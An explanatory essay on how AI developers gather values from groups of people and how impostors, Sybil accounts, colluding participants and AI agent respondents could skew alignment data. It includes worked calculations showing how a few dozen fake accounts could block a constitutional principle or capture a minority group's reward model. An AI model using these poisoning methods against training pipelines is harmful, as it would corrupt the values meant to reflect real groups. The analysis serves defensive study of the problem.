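# Self-declared identity and manipulation when AI developers gather human values

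## How AI developers collect values from groups of people

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get most of their abilities from predicting text. This does not settle how they should behave, such as how blunt to be, when to refuse a request, or how to handle a question about abortion. Developers decide such matters partly with preference data, which consists of ratings, comparisons, votes or written principles from people. At first these people were mostly hired raters, and developers paid little attention to whom they represented. Since 2023, several companies and research groups have sought participants from particular countries, age groups, ethnic groups and political camps, so that a model's values come from more than one part of society.

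These projects rely heavily on self-identification, the rule that a person's own statement settles which group they belong to. Someone who ticks "conservative" counts as a conservative. The rule has merits, especially since no fixed list of groups fits how people around the world see themselves. But if some participants misstate who they are, or one person poses as twenty, the model may take on values that no actual group holds.

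### How a judgement reaches the model

The most common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. From many thousands of such picks the developer trains a second program, the reward model, which gives any answer A a score r(A). The usual assumption, which statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry model, ties the scores to the picks:

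P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores mean the raters split evenly, and a wider gap means a more lopsided split. The language model then produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. A newer method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

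*Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers choose values and data, describes the early raters at Anthropic, the company behind Claude. In 2022 they were mainly US workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and Anthropic picked out the most prolific. Freelancers from the site Upwork came later. The group was 68% White, about 80% were 45 or younger, and more than 70% had a university education.

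Developers can instead write the values down in a constitution, which is a list of principles in ordinary language. Anthropic's Constitutional AI trains a model to follow one. An AI system uses a principle to choose between two answers, and its choices replace the human choices used in RLHF. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) used principles of the form "Choose the response that is most respectful". A single principle in the constitution can affect a great many of these choices, whereas a single human rating is one among tens of thousands. A constitution open to public proposals is therefore probably a better target for manipulation than human ratings are.

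### What an average leaves out

RLHF normally fits one reward model to all raters. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes this as implicit averaging that favours the majority. Training can favour the majority far more than an average would. Suppose 70% of raters prefer answer A and 30% prefer B. A reward model that fits these choices scores A higher than B by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model, then in the ideal case training multiplies the odds of giving A over B by e^(0.85/β). With β at 0.1, a typical setting, a model that began at even odds ends up giving A nearly 5,000 times as often as B, even though 30% of raters preferred B.

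OpenAI acknowledged in its original RLHF paper that it was aligning its model only to "a specific human reference group for a specific application" (quoted in Peter and Devlin, 2025, *Decentralising LLM Alignment*).

A result that is better on average can also be worse for a minority. In simulations for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) repeatedly drew 100 people from a US sample, let them choose their favourite of 21 language models, and measured how well the choice suited everyone else. The models chosen by panels of 100 white participants appeared to suit the population as a whole better than those chosen by representative panels of the same size, but they suited non-white people less well. No model pleased most people, since US participants who were shown the winning model next to three others picked it at most 45% of the time.

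Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to make AI behaviour reflect the differing values of many people or groups rather than a single average. The proposals that Ali and colleagues review include models that users can steer towards a stated perspective, models whose spread of answers matches the spread in a population, and models that offer several reasonable answers at once. There is some evidence that keeping disagreement in the training data is useful. In Ali and colleagues' data, raters of the same answer disagreed 85.3% of the time, and a model trained on every individual rating cut toxic output about 53% more than one trained on majority votes.

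Developers can miss some of people's values before they count any votes, because a participant who can choose only among four similar answers cannot express a different value. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, compared 15,000 people in five countries with 21 language models and found that the models' English answers matched only 41% of human preferences.

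Whatever the remedy, a developer who wants to serve distinct groups has to know which group each person belongs to. The answer to the demographic question at the end of the survey then becomes an input to the model, rather than just background information.

### One participant, from recruitment to training

In Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,002 US adults to write and vote on rules for a chatbot. Ali and colleagues gathered 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. PRISM, whose data date from late 2023, links 1,500 people born in 75 countries to their 8,011 conversations with language models.

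Ali's team and the PRISM team both recruited through Prolific, an opt-in panel, which is a pool of people who sign up to take surveys, usually for pay. Panel members answer questions about themselves when they join, and researchers use the stored answers to decide whom to invite. For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues drew samples of 300 people in Britain and 300 in the United States to match the census on age, ethnicity and gender, and set up 33 further studies for individual countries. Collective Constitutional AI used the survey company PureSpectrum and matched its sample on age, gender, income and geography. It could not balance the sample by race because PureSpectrum's tools did not track it.

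Participants' identity already matters before a survey opens, and the evidence for it is mainly what they said about themselves earlier. Researchers can at least ask again and compare the answers. *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (2023) asked workers from Prolific for their ethnicity and found many discrepancies with the ethnicity on file. People whom Prolific listed as Latino or Hispanic often described themselves as White. The paper concluded that such mismatches "are not necessarily errors", which seems right, since a person can be both. It excluded a smaller number of people, some because their reported age did not match and some because they failed an attention check. In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues kept participants whose Prolific details proved outdated or incorrect.

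Developers next screen participants, mostly for effort. Huang and colleagues asked people which topics they had lately discussed and which they had read about, hid "Generative AI/Chat GPT" among options such as food and the economy, and admitted those who ticked it both times. Pilots without this filter had brought in spam. Ali and colleagues admitted only workers with an approval rating above 95% on Prolific, included two attention checks, removed anyone who finished in under five minutes, and looked for people who gave the same rating to everything. About a quarter of recruits failed at least one test. All four measures test care, so a person who answers carefully but lies about being Black would pass them.

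Ali and colleagues let participants decline any demographic question, so nobody had to invent an answer. PRISM let participants describe their ethnicity and religion in their own words. PRISM's researchers then sorted these descriptions by hand into categories for statistical analysis, so each participant's category depended on the researchers' judgement as well as the participant's own.

The answers took different forms. In Collective Constitutional AI, participants used a modified version of Polis, an online tool on which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The team supplied 21 starting statements and required 30 votes before anyone could add another, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. The process produced 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes, and moderators cut the statements to 275. Ali's participants each rated five chatbot answers on five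 qualities, including toxicity and helpfulness, using a five-point scale. PRISM's participants talked to models about subjects they chose and gave ratings on a slider that ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

At this stage, the number of people matters more than their identity, since each person is supposed to count once. The chart of opinion groups in Collective Constitutional AI shows 708 people in one group and 386 in the other. The total of 1,094 is 92 more than the official sample. There may well be an ordinary explanation, such as people who voted without finishing the survey.

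The collections differ in whether declared identity affects how responses are aggregated. Polis ignores it and sorts voters into opinion groups by how they voted. Huang and colleagues then ranked statements by group-aware consensus, which multiplies the agreement rates of all the opinion groups. They took statements from the top of that ranking until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution. A false age or income could get someone into the sample but would have had no further effect. Ali and colleagues instead divided their ratings by declared gender, politics and ethnicity. PRISM allows the same kind of division, which can change the result considerably. The model mistral-7b rose seven places in the ranking when only participants from Africa were counted.

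Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one from the public and one from Anthropic. The model with the public constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test and did about as well as the other at mathematics and language. The public constitution seems to have had little influence on later products. According to Peter and Devlin, Anthropic adopted only one of the publicly voted principles in its subsequent models.

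Ali and colleagues trained separate models on the feedback of different groups. Models trained on feedback from liberals scored 5.0 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on feedback from conservatives, and the gap between models trained on White and Black feedback was 4.7 points. Participants' declared identities determined which model their ratings trained, and those declarations were the only evidence of identity. The sample had only 138 Black participants, so if 14 of them had falsely claimed to be Black, they would have supplied about a tenth of the feedback used to train that group's model.

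### The collections of 2025 and 2026

Newer projects are larger or more international, and some check annotators' effort much more strictly. For the Community Alignment dataset, Meta's researchers hired 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India through a data-labelling vendor, in two waves between April and October 2025. All annotators completed a training phase in which 9.4% of tasks were attention tests with only one sensible answer, and anyone who failed two was removed. Auditors read samples of annotators' written explanations for their choices. Zhang and colleagues report removing more than 350 people who failed multiple quality or performance checks, for reasons that included copied text and suspected use of AI tools.

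They also made one check related to identity, confirming that annotators outside India were native speakers of the relevant language. Language is sensible to test because it is hard to fake for long, but it does not reveal a person's age, ethnicity or education. The vendor could not deliver the mix of those traits that Meta had asked for. The second wave sought out groups that the first had missed, and the researchers then used an algorithm to select a group of 2,215 people balanced on self-declared age, gender and ethnicity.

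OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people living in 19 countries. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 sensitive prompts and explained the rankings. The company compared the results with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and changed some passages. OpenAI published aggregate figures on who took part and said that participants had to be able to read English. It did not name a recruitment firm or describe any identity checks. Staff reviewed every proposed change, which limits what a manipulator could achieve, but a reviewer who sees only a skewed summary of public opinion may not notice the skew. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms the company is investing in.

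The Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues* are recurring online discussions about AI, with demographic data from Prolific and sessions of 15 to 60 minutes. The organization says one round included 1,000 people from around 70 countries. Prolific says it gives each world region a share of places equal to its share of world population. It balances the sample by sex and country in regions where it has many panel members, but accepts anyone from the region, first come, first served, where it has few. The looser rule therefore applies in the regions where a few people lying about where they live would affect the results most. Stanford FSI, a research institute at Stanford University, describes a different kind of forum, in which nationally representative samples from the United States and India read vetted briefings and questioned experts before giving their views.

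In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained new models on the PRISM data and invited the original participants back after two years to try them; 530 people from 52 countries did. Their return is somewhat reassuring because it shows that someone still uses each account. But matching people to their earlier data by account doesn't confirm that their 2023 profiles were true. If a profile was false then, new models trained on the data still learn from it.

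| Collection | Participants | Recruited through | What stood behind a declared identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, Huang and colleagues | 1,002 US adults | PureSpectrum | The company's demographic records, without race |
| PRISM, Kirk and colleagues | 1,500 people born in 75 countries | Prolific | Panel profile and own description; people with wrong profiles stayed in |
| Group-specific models, Ali and colleagues | 1,095 people in the US and Germany | Prolific | Own answers |
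| Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues | 3,603 people in five countries | Labelling vendor | Native language confirmed, except in India |
| Collective alignment, OpenAI | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Not named | No check described |
| Global Dialogues, Collective Intelligence Project | 1,000 in one round | Prolific | Demographic data from the panel |

### Five ways to distort the result

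An impostor is a real person who claims a group membership or trait they do not have. The most obvious motive is money. Panels invite people to paid studies based on their profiles, so a more useful profile brings more work. Meta's vendor set hourly rates between $28 and $90 based on education and country, which gives applicants a reason to misreport either. The motive could also be political. Someone who dislikes how chatbots talk about a minority might answer as a member of it, and the developer would then treat those ratings as the minority's own.

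In a Sybil attack, one person or organisation takes part through many accounts that pass as separate people. A survey-taker could do this to be paid several times, and a political campaign could do it to cast extra votes. Ten accounts would have made up about one per cent of the sample in Collective Constitutional AI. A trade group might also want chatbots to stay neutral about the health effects of its product, and a principle to that effect would look harmless on a list of public suggestions. The political and commercial motives are inferences from what is at stake, but the spam and inattention that came with paid participation are documented.

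AI agent respondents are AI systems that complete a survey or vote in place of a person. The usual motive is presumably pay again, since an agent can finish in seconds what takes a person an hour, but agents also make a large Sybil attack easy. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each returning participant. The simulated participants ranked the competing models in roughly the same order as the real ones, but they predicted individuals' preferences poorly and were far more uniform. A dataset full of such respondents might therefore give a believable overall result while losing the differences between people that it was collected to capture. Models newer than GPT-4o may well imitate individuals better.

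Participants can collude without faking their identities, by coordinating their answers or votes to gain more influence than they would have separately. For example, an advocacy group might ask its members to join a panel and support the same five statements, or a company might ask its staff to do so. In systems that give participants a budget of votes to allocate, such as the research tool Inclusive.AI, they could also trade votes. Even a perfect identity check would not exclude them, and it is not obvious that all of them have done something wrong, since persuading others to vote one's way is ordinary politics.

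People who truthfully report belonging to a group may still exaggerate their views. Suppose 100 people rate an answer from 1 to 100 and the developer takes the mean. A participant who thinks the answer deserves 60, but expects most others to rate it low, can raise the mean by 0.4 points by entering 100. Participants in Collective Constitutional AI knew that their votes would help to instruct a real chatbot, so anyone who cared about the outcome had some reason to exaggerate. Meta's instructions asked annotators to be "honest and authentic", but asking does not prevent exaggeration. Pay can also lead annotators to suppress their views. Peter and Devlin cite research in which annotators gave the answers they thought the client wanted instead of their own. Removing people who exaggerate would exclude genuine members of the group, so any remedy has to lie in how the developer combines the answers.

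## How group weights and consensus rules magnify false participants

The way developers combine answers also affects how much influence a false participant can have. Many developers give small groups more weight than their share of the sample so that large groups don't outvote them. That extra weight goes to whoever is counted as a member. If a group controls a share S of the result and n people are counted as its members, each of them controls S/n on average. Raising S therefore increases an impostor's influence as much as a genuine member's, and each member has more influence when n is smaller.

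### Survey weights

A survey weight is the number by which a researcher multiplies a respondent's answer so that the sample matches the population. In the simplest case:

weight = (group's share of the population) / (group's share of the sample)

Suppose a group makes up 2% of the population but only 0.5% of a sample of 1,000. Its five members each get a weight of 4, so together they count as 20 people, while everyone else gets a weight of about 0.98. Someone who falsely claims to belong to the underrepresented group has roughly four times the influence they would have had by answering honestly.

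Suppose a group has five respondents and is weighted to count for 2% of a national result. If one of the five is an impostor, that person supplies 0.4% of the national result and 20% of the group's. The 20% matters more in pluralistic alignment, where developers often want the group's own result. Weighting limits the damage to the national result, because the group still counts for 2% if five more impostors join. But impostors then supply 60% of the group's answers, and each genuine member counts half as much as before, because the weight of each of the ten claimants falls to about 2.

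The best-known case of a heavily weighted respondent involved no known deception. During the 2016 presidential campaign, the University of Southern California (USC) and the Los Angeles Times ran the Daybreak poll, which repeatedly surveyed the same panel and generally had Donald Trump ahead when other polls had Hillary Clinton ahead. Nate Cohn of the New York Times traced part of the difference to a 19-year-old black man in Illinois who supported Trump and was weighted heavily because the panel had few young black men. Andrew Gelman's *Mister P can solve problems with survey weighting* (2016) quotes Cohn's finding that this man's weight reached 30 times the average and that he alone put Trump's support among black voters in double digits. FlowingData's *how one man shifts national polls* (2016) also quotes Cohn's article, which reported that the man was one of around 3,000 panelists, that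 his weight reached 300 times the smallest in the poll, and that he could improve Trump's margin by a point.

The pollsters thought this was overstated. The Los Angeles Times, in *No, one 19-year-old Trump supporter probably isn’t distorting the polling averages* (2016), put his effect at "often less than a point" and pointed out that another heavily weighted young black man in the panel backed Clinton. Arie Kapteyn, who directed the USC centre behind the poll, wrote that leaving the Trump supporter out would move the popular vote estimate by less than one percent. The two sides' figures are compatible. A weight of 30 among 3,000 people is 1% of the total. In a close race, removing a supporter with that weight moves the gap between the candidates by about a point, but his candidate's share by only about half a point.

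The young man ended up in a scarce category because of who he was. An impostor can choose one.

The same poll had a less famous problem that did involve false answers. Its pollsters also weighted people by how they said they had voted in 2012, so that 48% of the sample were non-voters and the rest matched the actual result. The Los Angeles Times conceded that some people claim to have voted for the winner when they did not. These people count towards the fixed share for Obama voters, so real Obama voters get too little weight and the poll tilts towards the Republican. When the paper removed this weighting, the result generally moved by one to two points, and in three of the 14 weeks a Trump lead became a Clinton lead. Not all of that shift came from false claims, because the weighting also corrected real imbalances. Still, the many people who misreported their vote may well have distorted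 the poll more than its most heavily weighted respondent did.

Pollsters can cap weights, which is called trimming. This limits any one person's influence but leaves scarce groups under-represented, which is why Kapteyn's team decided against it. Using coarser categories is a similar compromise. The Princeton Election Consortium's *The Virtues of the L.A. Times Poll* describes how Ernie Tedeschi reweighted the poll's public data with census demographics and got results closer to the polling average.

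Gelman argues for a different method, multilevel regression and poststratification. It estimates opinion in each demographic category partly from similar categories, then weights the estimates by each category's size in the population. The lone young man would then have had much less influence on the estimate. Gelman also notes that the method gives the wrong answer if the panel has more supporters of one candidate than its demographics would predict. The method would presumably also limit the influence of one impostor, but do little about fifty who agree with each other.

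AI developers can produce the same effect as weights by balancing a sample on self-declared traits. When Meta's researchers balanced their annotators this way, a person who reported a rare trait was presumably more likely to be kept in the sample than someone who reported a common one.

### Group-aware consensus

Collective Constitutional AI ranked statements by group-aware consensus. For a statement s and a set of opinion groups G, the score is

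GAC(s) = ∏ P(agree | g, s), taken over every group g in G

where P(agree | g, s) is the estimated chance that a random member of group g agrees with s. Polis places participants on a two-dimensional map on which people who vote alike sit close together, then uses a standard clustering method called k-means to divide the map into groups. For Huang and colleagues, these were the groups of 708 and 386 people.

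Group size does not appear in the formula, so a group of 386 people can lower a score as much as a group of 708. The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit that develops Polis, intends this. Its *Group Informed Consensus*, which uses a slightly different name for the same score, explains that one small, united group can keep a statement from scoring high even if every other group supports it unanimously.

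Anyone who can add members to the small group can borrow this veto. Suppose 95% of the larger group and 90% of the smaller one agree with a statement. Its score is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, comfortably above 0.723, the lowest score that earned a place in the public constitution. Now add x false members to the smaller group, all of whom disagree. The group's agreement rate shrinks by the factor 386/(386 + x), and so does the score. In general, to push a statement from score S below a threshold T through a group of n voters, an attacker needs

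x > n × (S/T − 1)

Here S/T − 1 is about 0.183, and 0.183 × 386 is 70.5, so 71 false members are enough to make the statement fail. They would be 6% of all participants, and 88% of participants would still agree with it. Pushing overall approval below half would take about 946 false members.

These figures assume that everyone votes on every statement, which participants were not expected to do. Each of the 275 statements received about 139 votes on average. If both groups voted at the same rate, about 49 of those votes came from the smaller group, and the formula then gives nine false votes.

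| False disagreements needed against the example statement | If all 1,094 people vote on it | If 139 people vote on it |
|---|---|---|
| Cast from the smaller group | 71 | 9 |
| Cast from the larger group | 130 | 17 |
| Cast from anywhere, to push overall approval to half | About 946 | About 120 |

Many real statements were easier to block than this one. The median score was 0.70, so many lay close to the cut-off. Fifteen false members would be enough to push a statement scoring 0.75 below the cut-off, or two votes if only 49 members of the smaller group had voted on it. Raising a statement's score is harder than lowering it. In a group where 80% already agree, one more disagreement moves the rate about four times as far as one more agreement. Group-aware consensus is therefore more vulnerable to people who want to keep a principle out of a constitution than to people who want to add one.

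The same accounts can also attack several statements. They may have to do so to block an idea, since participants often proposed the same idea in different words. Huang and colleagues merged similar statements by hand, and an idea would probably survive if one popular wording of it did.

The calculation's main assumption is that Polis places the false accounts in the smaller group, which it will do only if they vote like that group on most other statements. If it places them in the larger group, the attacker needs nearly twice as many. If they are numerous and alike enough for k-means to treat them as a third group, the attack gets much stronger, because the score is then multiplied by an extra factor close to zero.

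Polis also smooths its estimates by adding one agreement and two votes to each group's count, so a group with no votes on a statement gets an agreement rate of one half. Smoothing slightly lowers high rates and reduces the nine votes to eight. The calculation also treats the cut-off as fixed, although it actually depended on how the other statements scored.

The two groups together have more members than the official sample of 1,002. The reported average of 34 votes per person also suggests that more than 1,100 people voted. If the smaller group is scaled down in proportion to the official total, 65 false members are enough instead of 71.

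The grouping itself appears to be fragile. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) took complete votes from two French election surveys, hid some of them, and checked whether different scores still ranked the candidates in the same order. Group-aware consensus became noticeably less reliable once fewer than half the votes were visible. When the study also simulated how Polis chooses which statements to show people, the ranking at low voting rates tended to run opposite to the ranking from complete votes. In Collective Constitutional AI, people voted on about 13% of the statements, well within the unreliable range. Even with complete data, the clustering led group-aware consensus to rank François Bayrou 11th out of 12, even though he was a centrist with 47% approval among the 2007 voters. Fragile groups make an attack less predictable, since the attacker cannot be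 sure which groups the fake accounts will be placed in, but a handful of accounts might also shift the groups for everyone.

Blair and colleagues propose scores that average over many ways of dividing the voters. One of these, pairwise disagreement, adds up how often each pair of people who approve a statement differ on other statements. If everyone votes on everything, a false account that disapproves of a statement does the same harm whichever camp it has joined, so it no longer gains extra influence by joining a small one. However, a small camp of real people also loses its veto.

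### Training for the worst-off group

Developers can also build protection for small groups into training. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proposed one of the first methods of this kind. It fits a separate reward model to each group and looks for the language model π that solves

maximise over π: [ minimum over groups u of the average reward r_u ] − β × (distance from the original model)

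The distance term is the usual penalty for drifting. The minimum comes from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, under which a society should do as well as possible for its worst-off members.

The method first sorts people into a chosen number of groups. It assigns each person to the group whose reward model best explains that person's choices, refits each reward model to the group's new members, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. It then trains the language model in steps, each time finding the group with the lowest average reward and adjusting the language model to raise that group's reward.

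In a small test with GPT-2, an early language model, 80% of simulated people wanted film reviews to be positive and 20% wanted them short. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were positive and short. In a larger test, GPT-4 simulated two groups of annotators with opposing tastes. When the groups were equal in size, the disadvantaged group preferred the MaxMin model's answers to the starting model's 60% of the time in one dataset, compared with 52% for the ordinary RLHF model's answers.

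Suppose 970 raters belong to group A and 30 to group B, and all of them prefer answers that state a product's health risks plainly to answers that stay neutral. Then 31 impostors join, claim to belong to B, and always choose the neutral answer. They outnumber B's genuine members, so B's reward model scores neutral answers higher. If each group's reward is 1 for its favourite answer and 0 for the other, and p is the share of plain answers the model gives, then group A's average reward is p and group B's is 1 − p. Ignoring the drift penalty, the smaller of these two rewards is largest when p is one half.

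So 3% of the raters have moved the model from always stating the risks to stating them half the time. With a single reward model fitted to everyone, 97% of choices would have favoured the plain answer, and the model would have kept giving it nearly always. The change affects every user, including the 30 real members of B, whose preferences it was meant to reflect. The exact split depends on how the developer puts the groups' rewards on a common scale, because comparisons determine only the difference between two rewards, not their level, but the minimum ignores the group's size whatever scale the developer chooses.

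Later methods reduce this problem somewhat. *APPA* (2026) criticises MaxMin-RLHF for discarding every group's contribution except that of the worst-off group at each step. A captured group that always seemed dissatisfied would therefore control every update. *APPA* gives every group some weight at each step and adjusts the weights during training. This should prevent one group from controlling training completely, though a group that seems badly served can presumably still gain extra weight.

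*SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) also found that MaxMin-RLHF serves a minority worse as its share of the data shrinks, because the program has to learn the group's reward model from very few comparisons. Scarce data make it easier for a few false comparisons to change what the program learns. The paper's own method learns traits that the groups share. This may limit how far impostors can pull one group's reward model away from the rest, but the method was designed for sparse data, not attacks.

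### Declared groups and inferred groups

A false participant enters a group differently depending on whether people declare their group or a program infers it. Remesh, an online discussion platform that the United Nations has used for peacebuilding in Libya, typically works with groups that the organisers name in advance, such as Israelis and Palestinians. According to Blair and colleagues, it scores a statement by its lowest approval rate in any group. An impostor can join such a group with one false answer and then vote in any way without leaving it. But a declared group is defined by something other than how its members vote, so an organiser can in principle ask for evidence of membership or compare the answer with one the person gave earlier.

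Polis and MaxMin-RLHF infer groups from votes or choices, so falsely declaring an identity has no effect. Strictly speaking, an inferred group cannot have impostors, because anyone who votes like its members is one of them. An attacker has to vote with the group often enough for the program to place the account there, and those votes support things the group really wants. This is a drawback for the attacker, but it may be a small one. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Group* notes that organisers could also define groups by people's answers to a few hand-picked statements. An attacker who knew those statements could join a group with only a few votes.

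The best evidence about inferred groups comes from Community Notes, the system on X in which contributors add context to misleading posts. It infers each contributor's viewpoint from past ratings and publishes a note only if people with different viewpoints find it helpful. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues at Stanford and X, 2026) showed in simulations on real data that coordinated accounts could build rating histories that made them look politically diverse, then agree on a chosen note. Up to 10.7% of notes that scored below the median could be lifted over the publication threshold with fewer than ten ratings. The simulations covered only the core of the system, and X runs other checks on top of it. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites separate simulations of the opposite attack, in which a coordinated 5 to 20% of raters suppressed helpful notes. The 71 accounts in the Polis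 example made up 6% of participants, near the bottom of that range.

X has since added a defence that does not depend on knowing contributors' identities. It recalculates a note's score using only ratings it requested from contributors, and holds the note back if the two scores differ too much. An attacker can therefore no longer simply send accounts to rate a chosen note. Selvam and colleagues estimate that asking a random 1% of contributors would force an attacker to keep about 100 times as many accounts. Organisers of a value-gathering exercise could, at least when scoring contested principles, assign statements at random and ignore votes on statements that a person sought out. Polis already chooses which statements to show, but not at random.

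Even without attackers, groups inferred from voting patterns protect only people who vote alike. If the members of an ethnic minority disagree on most statements, no cluster will correspond to them, and the one principle they share will get no special protection. Groups based on declared identity would protect it.

Flagging people who declare one group but vote like another would catch some impostors. It would also flag the young man in Illinois, who appears to have been who he said he was.

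### The cost of dropping the rules

But abandoning these rules would let the majority dominate again. With plain approval, a statement that all 708 members of the larger group support and all 386 members of the smaller group reject would pass with 65% approval. Without weights, the group that makes up 2% of the population would stay at 0.5% of the sample. Small groups would then lose out every time, whereas manipulation hurts them only when someone attempts it.

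Chakraborty and colleagues measured the loss by training a single reward model on two groups of simulated users with different tastes. The model predicted the second group's choices correctly 70% of the time when the groups were equal in size, but only 42% of the time, worse than chance, when the first group was ten times as large. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) concludes, from controlled data with groups fixed in advance, that averaging systematically under-serves minorities and that later corrections treat only the symptoms.

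*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) compares two models in a short proof. The first gives most people satisfaction u and a small share ε of people satisfaction v. The second gives the majority Δ more and the minority Δ less. The second model's average is higher by (1 − 2ε)Δ, so a developer who maximises the average will choose it whenever ε is below one half. A developer who maximises the minimum will choose the first model, however small ε is. The proof concerns real people, but ε could also be the share of raters who are impostors, and maximising the minimum would protect them equally well.

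Some rules fall between these extremes. Blair and colleagues describe a family of scores with an adjustable setting p, in which p = 1 gives plain approval and lower values move the score towards the lowest approval rate in any group. In the Polis example, the 71 false members cut plain approval from 93% to 88% and the lowest group's rate from 90% to 76%, so a lower p protects small groups more but also lets false members change the score more. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead tie the most that a group can gain by manipulation to its share of the population. The best compromise depends partly on how many false members a developer should expect in a small group, which surveys have measured.

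## People who claim an identity they do not have

Most people answer questions about themselves truthfully, even on websites that pay them per survey. But impostors can make up a large share of the people who claim to belong to a small group, because outsiders far outnumber members.

### Why impostors gather in small groups

Let p be a group's true share of the people taking a survey, l the rate at which outsiders claim to belong, and h the rate at which real members say they do. The share of claimants who are impostors is then

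s = (1 − p)l / ((1 − p)l + ph)

Suppose 10,000 people take a survey, and the 1% who belong to some group all say so. If 2% of the 9,900 outsiders also claim membership, there are 198 impostors and 100 real members, so about two thirds of the claimants are impostors. At the same 2% rate, impostors would be about 15% of the claimants if the group were a tenth of the population, and 2% if it were half. As a rule of thumb, impostors outnumber the real members of a small group when the percentage of outsiders who claim membership is larger than the group's percentage of the population.

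It gets worse if members hide. If stigma keeps 40 of the 100 real members quiet, the impostors' share rises from 66% to 77%.

People who claim an identity they do not have can create what epidemiologists call the false-positive problem. *Gun Threats and Self-Defense Gun Use*, from the Harvard Injury Control Research Center, describes how David Hemenway used this problem to explain why surveys seemed to show Americans defending themselves with guns many millions of times a year.

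People who misreport their identity by mistake can distort results just as liars do. In 2008, 339 of about 30,000 people in a US election survey said they were not citizens, and a published study used their answers to argue that some non-citizens vote. *Dear Signers of the Open Letter*, a reply to the study's critics, quotes their objection that an error rate of 0.1% could undermine the result. If one citizen in a thousand ticks the wrong box, about 30 of the 339 are really citizens, and because many citizens vote, the survey could show non-citizens voting even if none did. *The Perils of Cherry Picking Low Frequency Events in Large Sample Surveys*, by Ansolabehere, Luks and Schaffner, argues more generally that even tiny errors can ruin findings about rare groups. According to the politics site Good Authority, a later round of the survey interviewed 19,533 people in both 2010 and 2012. Ansolabehere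 and colleagues found no voters among the 85 who said both times that they were not citizens.

### When lying pays

A 2% lying rate is a guess. The real rate depends on what people gain by lying and whether they can tell which answer the researcher wants. In *Lie for a Dime*, Chandler and Paolacci (2017) ran four studies on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and found that a substantial number of workers misrepresented their demographics or possessions to qualify. Some studies stated their requirements. In others, workers inferred them from having been turned away by the same study or from having taken similar ones. The paper's subtitle describes the pattern in the arithmetic above, where most answers to the screening questions are honest but most participants are impostors.

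Sharpe Wessling, Huber and Netzer (2017), in *MTurk Character Misrepresentation*, measured the problem by asking the same people twice. They first asked 1,108 US MTurk workers about religion, pets, sports equipment and many other topics, in eight surveys that paid the same whatever the answer. Later they offered the same workers paid studies open only to certain people, such as kayak owners, and asked the relevant question again. They classed workers who changed their answer to get in as impostors. In four of the studies, a control group answered the question again with nothing to gain by changing their answer.

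| Who could take part | Share of the panel who qualified | Impostors among paid participants | Changed answers in the control group | Entry rate of unqualified people, relative to qualified people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners of a dog or a cat | 70% | 24% | No control group | 74% |
| Owners of a dog and a cat | 19% | 71% | No control group | 57% |
| Kayak owners | 7% | 83% | 4% | 37% |
| People aged 50 or over | 13% | 43% | 0% | 11% |
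| People raised Catholic | 30% | 39% | 4% | 27% |
| Women | 49% | 25% | 0% | 32% |

The last column comes from rearranging the impostor formula:

l/h = (p / (1 − p)) × (s / (1 − s))

The column shows the chance that an unqualified panel member got into the study, divided by the chance that a qualified one did. Sharpe Wessling and colleagues report that between 49% and 89% of the people in a position to lie did so. These figures are too high, because they divided the share of impostors among participants by the share of unqualified people in the panel, which does not give a rate of lying. For kayaks, their method gives 89%, but an unqualified person was about 37% as likely to enter the study as an owner. Even the lowest figure in the column, 11% for age, is far above the 2% in the worked example. People lied although every survey opened with a notice that researchers could link their answers.

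The researchers suspect that people are more willing to lie about possessions than about stable traits such as age, but the pattern is weak. Men got into the study for women at nearly the same rate as people without kayaks got into the kayak study. The kayak study had far more impostors mainly because few people own kayaks.

The researchers' earlier studies suggest that some workers casually claim identities they do not have. One study of lung cancer treatment was for smokers over 50, and another on dislocated shoulders was for active athletes under 35. Seventeen per cent of the participants in the cancer study had also taken part in the shoulder study. In another case, nearly 900 workers began a study for people who had written more than ten Yelp reviews, and all but 33 left when the researcher asked for a screenshot as proof. Some of those who left may have been eligible but not wanted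 the bother of providing one.

Samples from professional survey firms can be just as unreliable. Bell and Gift (2022), in *Fraud in Online Surveys*, paid a well-known market research firm for a sample of current and former members of the US Army. They asked a question about saluting that former officers said anyone who had served could answer. They also asked about rank, unit and deployments, and checked the answers for careers that federal law or Army rules make impossible. They judged 81.8% of the responses invalid: 43.3% failed the saluting question, 35.5% passed it but described an impossible career, and 3.0% described a highly improbable one. The rate was similar in two rounds with different suppliers (83.7% and 78.9%).

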